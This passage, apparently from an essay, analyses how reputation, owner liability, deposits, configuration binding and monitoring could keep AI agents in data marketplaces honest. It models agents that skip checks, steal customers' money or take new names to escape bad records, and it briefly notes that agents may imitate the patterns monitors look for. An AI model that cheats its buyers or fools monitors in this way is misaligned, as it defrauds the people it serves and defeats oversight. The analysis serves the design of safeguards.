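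Deterrence instead requires future rounds, a sufficient chance that news of cheating will reach the seller's later partners, and a name that the seller would lose something by abandoning. It doesn't require a stable character. The threshold δqb ≥ c describes an agent that would cheat whenever it gained by cheating, and a good record can still keep that agent honest. Sellers also don't need to see others punished, because they can read the rule in advance.

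The main dispute is over sensitivity to sanctions. Hu and colleagues base it on feeling, citing evidence that social exclusion activates a brain region involved in physical pain. But the threshold requires only that an agent's choices depend on its expected payoffs, not that the agent suffer. The choices of the reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' gossip experiments largely seemed to depend on expected payoffs.

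Hu and colleagues answer that an agent's fear of punishment vanishes when its context resets. A model with fixed weights can't learn a lasting lesson from being punished, but it can act on a punishment described in its prompt, and the prompt can repeat that description at the start of every session, as the prompts did in those experiments. However, the owner writes the prompt, so whether the agent responds to its reputation depends on what the owner wants.

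### Holding the owner responsible

The most direct reply is to aim the incentive at the owner, who collects the earnings, remembers past losses and can rewrite the prompt. Hu and colleagues accept that this works while an identifiable company runs the agent, as with commercial services today. They expect it to fail as agents delegate to other agents, because the person at the end of the chain may take the blame without having understood or controlled what happened. It fails completely for agents without an owner, such as abandoned programs still running. Hu and colleagues say the market is moving in this direction and point to autonomous agents that control their own blockchain wallets, but they don't measure how common such agents are.

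Hu and colleagues also consider the objection that corporations have reputations without having bodies. They answer that a corporation's reputation works because shareholders, executives and employees bear the consequences. The same reasoning applies to an agent whose owner loses income when the agent's record gets worse. Their own objection therefore applies most strongly to agents without accountable owners, and less strongly to language-model agents in general.

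An owner's reputation restores the cooperation threshold and can make it easier to meet. Suppose an owner runs ten data sellers under one record, and after a bad mark, none of the ten gets help in the next round. Skipping one check still saves 1 but now risks ten times as much help, so honesty is worthwhile if the chance of discovery is at least 2.2%, compared with 22% for a single seller. If all ten skip at once, they save 10 but give buyers ten chances to notice, so a 2.5% chance of discovering each skip is enough to make honesty worthwhile. However, the shared record has to excuse accidents, because if each agent fails by accident one time in five and every failure counts, the owner would get a bad mark in 89% of rounds.

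For this to work, owners must not be able to change names either. Friedman and Resnick suggest that a trusted intermediary issue each person one permanent identifier per market. The intermediary can use a cryptographic blind signature to certify an identifier without seeing it, like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Participants would keep their privacy but couldn't return under a second certified name, and everyone would treat uncertified names with suspicion. In the model, this restores full cooperation, apart from mistakes, without dues. The intermediary is the kind of central authority that Douceur's result requires.

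Legal liability is a substitute for reputation, because a court that makes an agent's owner pay damages can deter cheating even if no future buyer hears of the case.

### Deposits

An agent or its owner can also put down a deposit that it loses if somebody proves the agent cheated. Suppose buyers discover one skipped check in ten, and the data seller loses one round of help for each discovery. The expected reputational loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.45, which is less than the 1 the seller saves by skipping. A deposit would have to be at least 10 to deter cheating by itself, but 5.5 is enough when combined with the reputational loss. If the seller can take a new name for free, it escapes the reputational loss, and the deposit has to be 10 again. The marketplace also has to hold the deposit until the buyer has had time to discover the bad addresses.

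Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, show why the deposit may have to grow with an agent's reputation. In their model, a better and longer record attracts more business, which increases both the income from staying honest and the amount an agent can steal. Suppose an agent with an excellent reputation handles 100 units of its customers' money each round. It can earn a fee of 10 by being honest, or steal 60 and spend 5 on starting again. If tying up the deposit costs 5% of its value per round, theft and honesty each bring in about 7.6 that round with a deposit of about 47, and theft brings in more with a smaller one.

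Gatta and colleagues call this comparison myopic because it leaves out what a good reputation earns later. If the agent can expect ten more rounds, counting the current one, honesty without any deposit brings 100. Theft brings 55 at once, so it is more profitable only if the new identity, should it survive, can expect to earn more than 50 over the remaining rounds. Slow rebuilding of reputation can therefore replace a deposit, whereas a market that quickly gives newcomers large jobs has to require larger deposits. Large deposits also make honest trade less profitable and exclude sellers that can't afford them.

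Hu and colleagues concede that large enough deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but object that this shifts the burden from reputation to economic regulation and does nothing about swappable parts, personas or memory. The objection is fair for a deposit that deters cheating by itself. A smaller deposit that only makes abandoning a name costly helps restore the threshold, because it gives a cheat a reason to stay and face its bad record. Both kinds of deposit require someone to establish that the seller cheated. Friedman and Resnick note that a simple entry fee needs no such judge, but a fee high enough to deter rich participants may exclude poor ones.

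### Tying the record to the program

If buyers worry that a seller has changed its model or prompt, the marketplace can attach ratings to the exact configuration. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes that earlier evidence should expire when an agent's version changes, so that the agent has to prove itself again. Hu and colleagues include a similar idea, configuration binding, in their alternative to reputation. A cryptographic proof could show that the configuration is unchanged without revealing the prompt.

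This mainly restores the ability to predict an agent's behavior from ratings. It even makes easy copying an advantage, because ratings of one copy are evidence about every other copy with the same configuration, tools and memory. But it can't expose a program with fixed instructions to cheat on large jobs.

Binding also gives cheats a new way to escape a bad record. If any change to an agent resets its reputation, a cheat can alter one word of its prompt and return as a newcomer. A marketplace could prevent this by letting good ratings expire with the old configuration while bad marks for cheating stay with the owner. It would still have to decide which changes count, which Hu and colleagues call the granularity problem. An agent's memory changes with every job, so if every change counted, it would never build up a record.

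### Dropping agents that earn badly

Punishment may still eliminate an agent that can't learn from it. If owners keep the configurations that earn the most and delete the rest, honest ones will spread wherever honesty earns more, as they do in the evolutionary models. The agents don't need to remember being punished or care about being deleted, because the owner's accounts record what each configuration earned.

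Hu and colleagues come closest to answering this reply when they discuss the "algorithmic corporation", a proposed legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property and appear in court. Its proposers expect competition for resources to produce entities that respond rationally to legal incentives. Hu and colleagues welcome the idea but say it restructures liability without making the agent itself accountable.

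Selection by owners can stand in for agents' sensitivity to sanctions, but it can't make up for names that are easy to replace. In the dues example, an agent that changes its name every round earns 50 when newcomers pay nothing, while an honest agent earns 40. Owners who choose agents by earnings would therefore keep the cheat. They would drop it if newcomers paid dues more than 24% of the time. Feldman and Chuang also warn in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* that incentive schemes based on reward and punishment become vulnerable when participants can discard their names. Selection is also slow, because owners see cheating reduce earnings only after bad marks have reached later buyers.

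### Constraints set in advance

Hu and colleagues would rather restrict what agents can do than rate them afterwards. Besides configuration binding, they propose real-time monitoring that compares an agent's actions with its declared specification, and automatic controls that restrict or stop an agent that deviates. For example, a marketplace could withhold payment until a log shows that the data seller queried the register for every address.

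They acknowledge that the system is unfinished. Agents may learn to imitate the behavioural patterns that monitors look for, insurers don't have the data to price the remaining risk, and nobody has studied how the controls would work together. The payment rule would stop a seller that never opens the file, but not one that queries an outdated register or ignores the answers. A buyer choosing between two sellers that both passed the monitor would still want to know whose lists had proved accurate.
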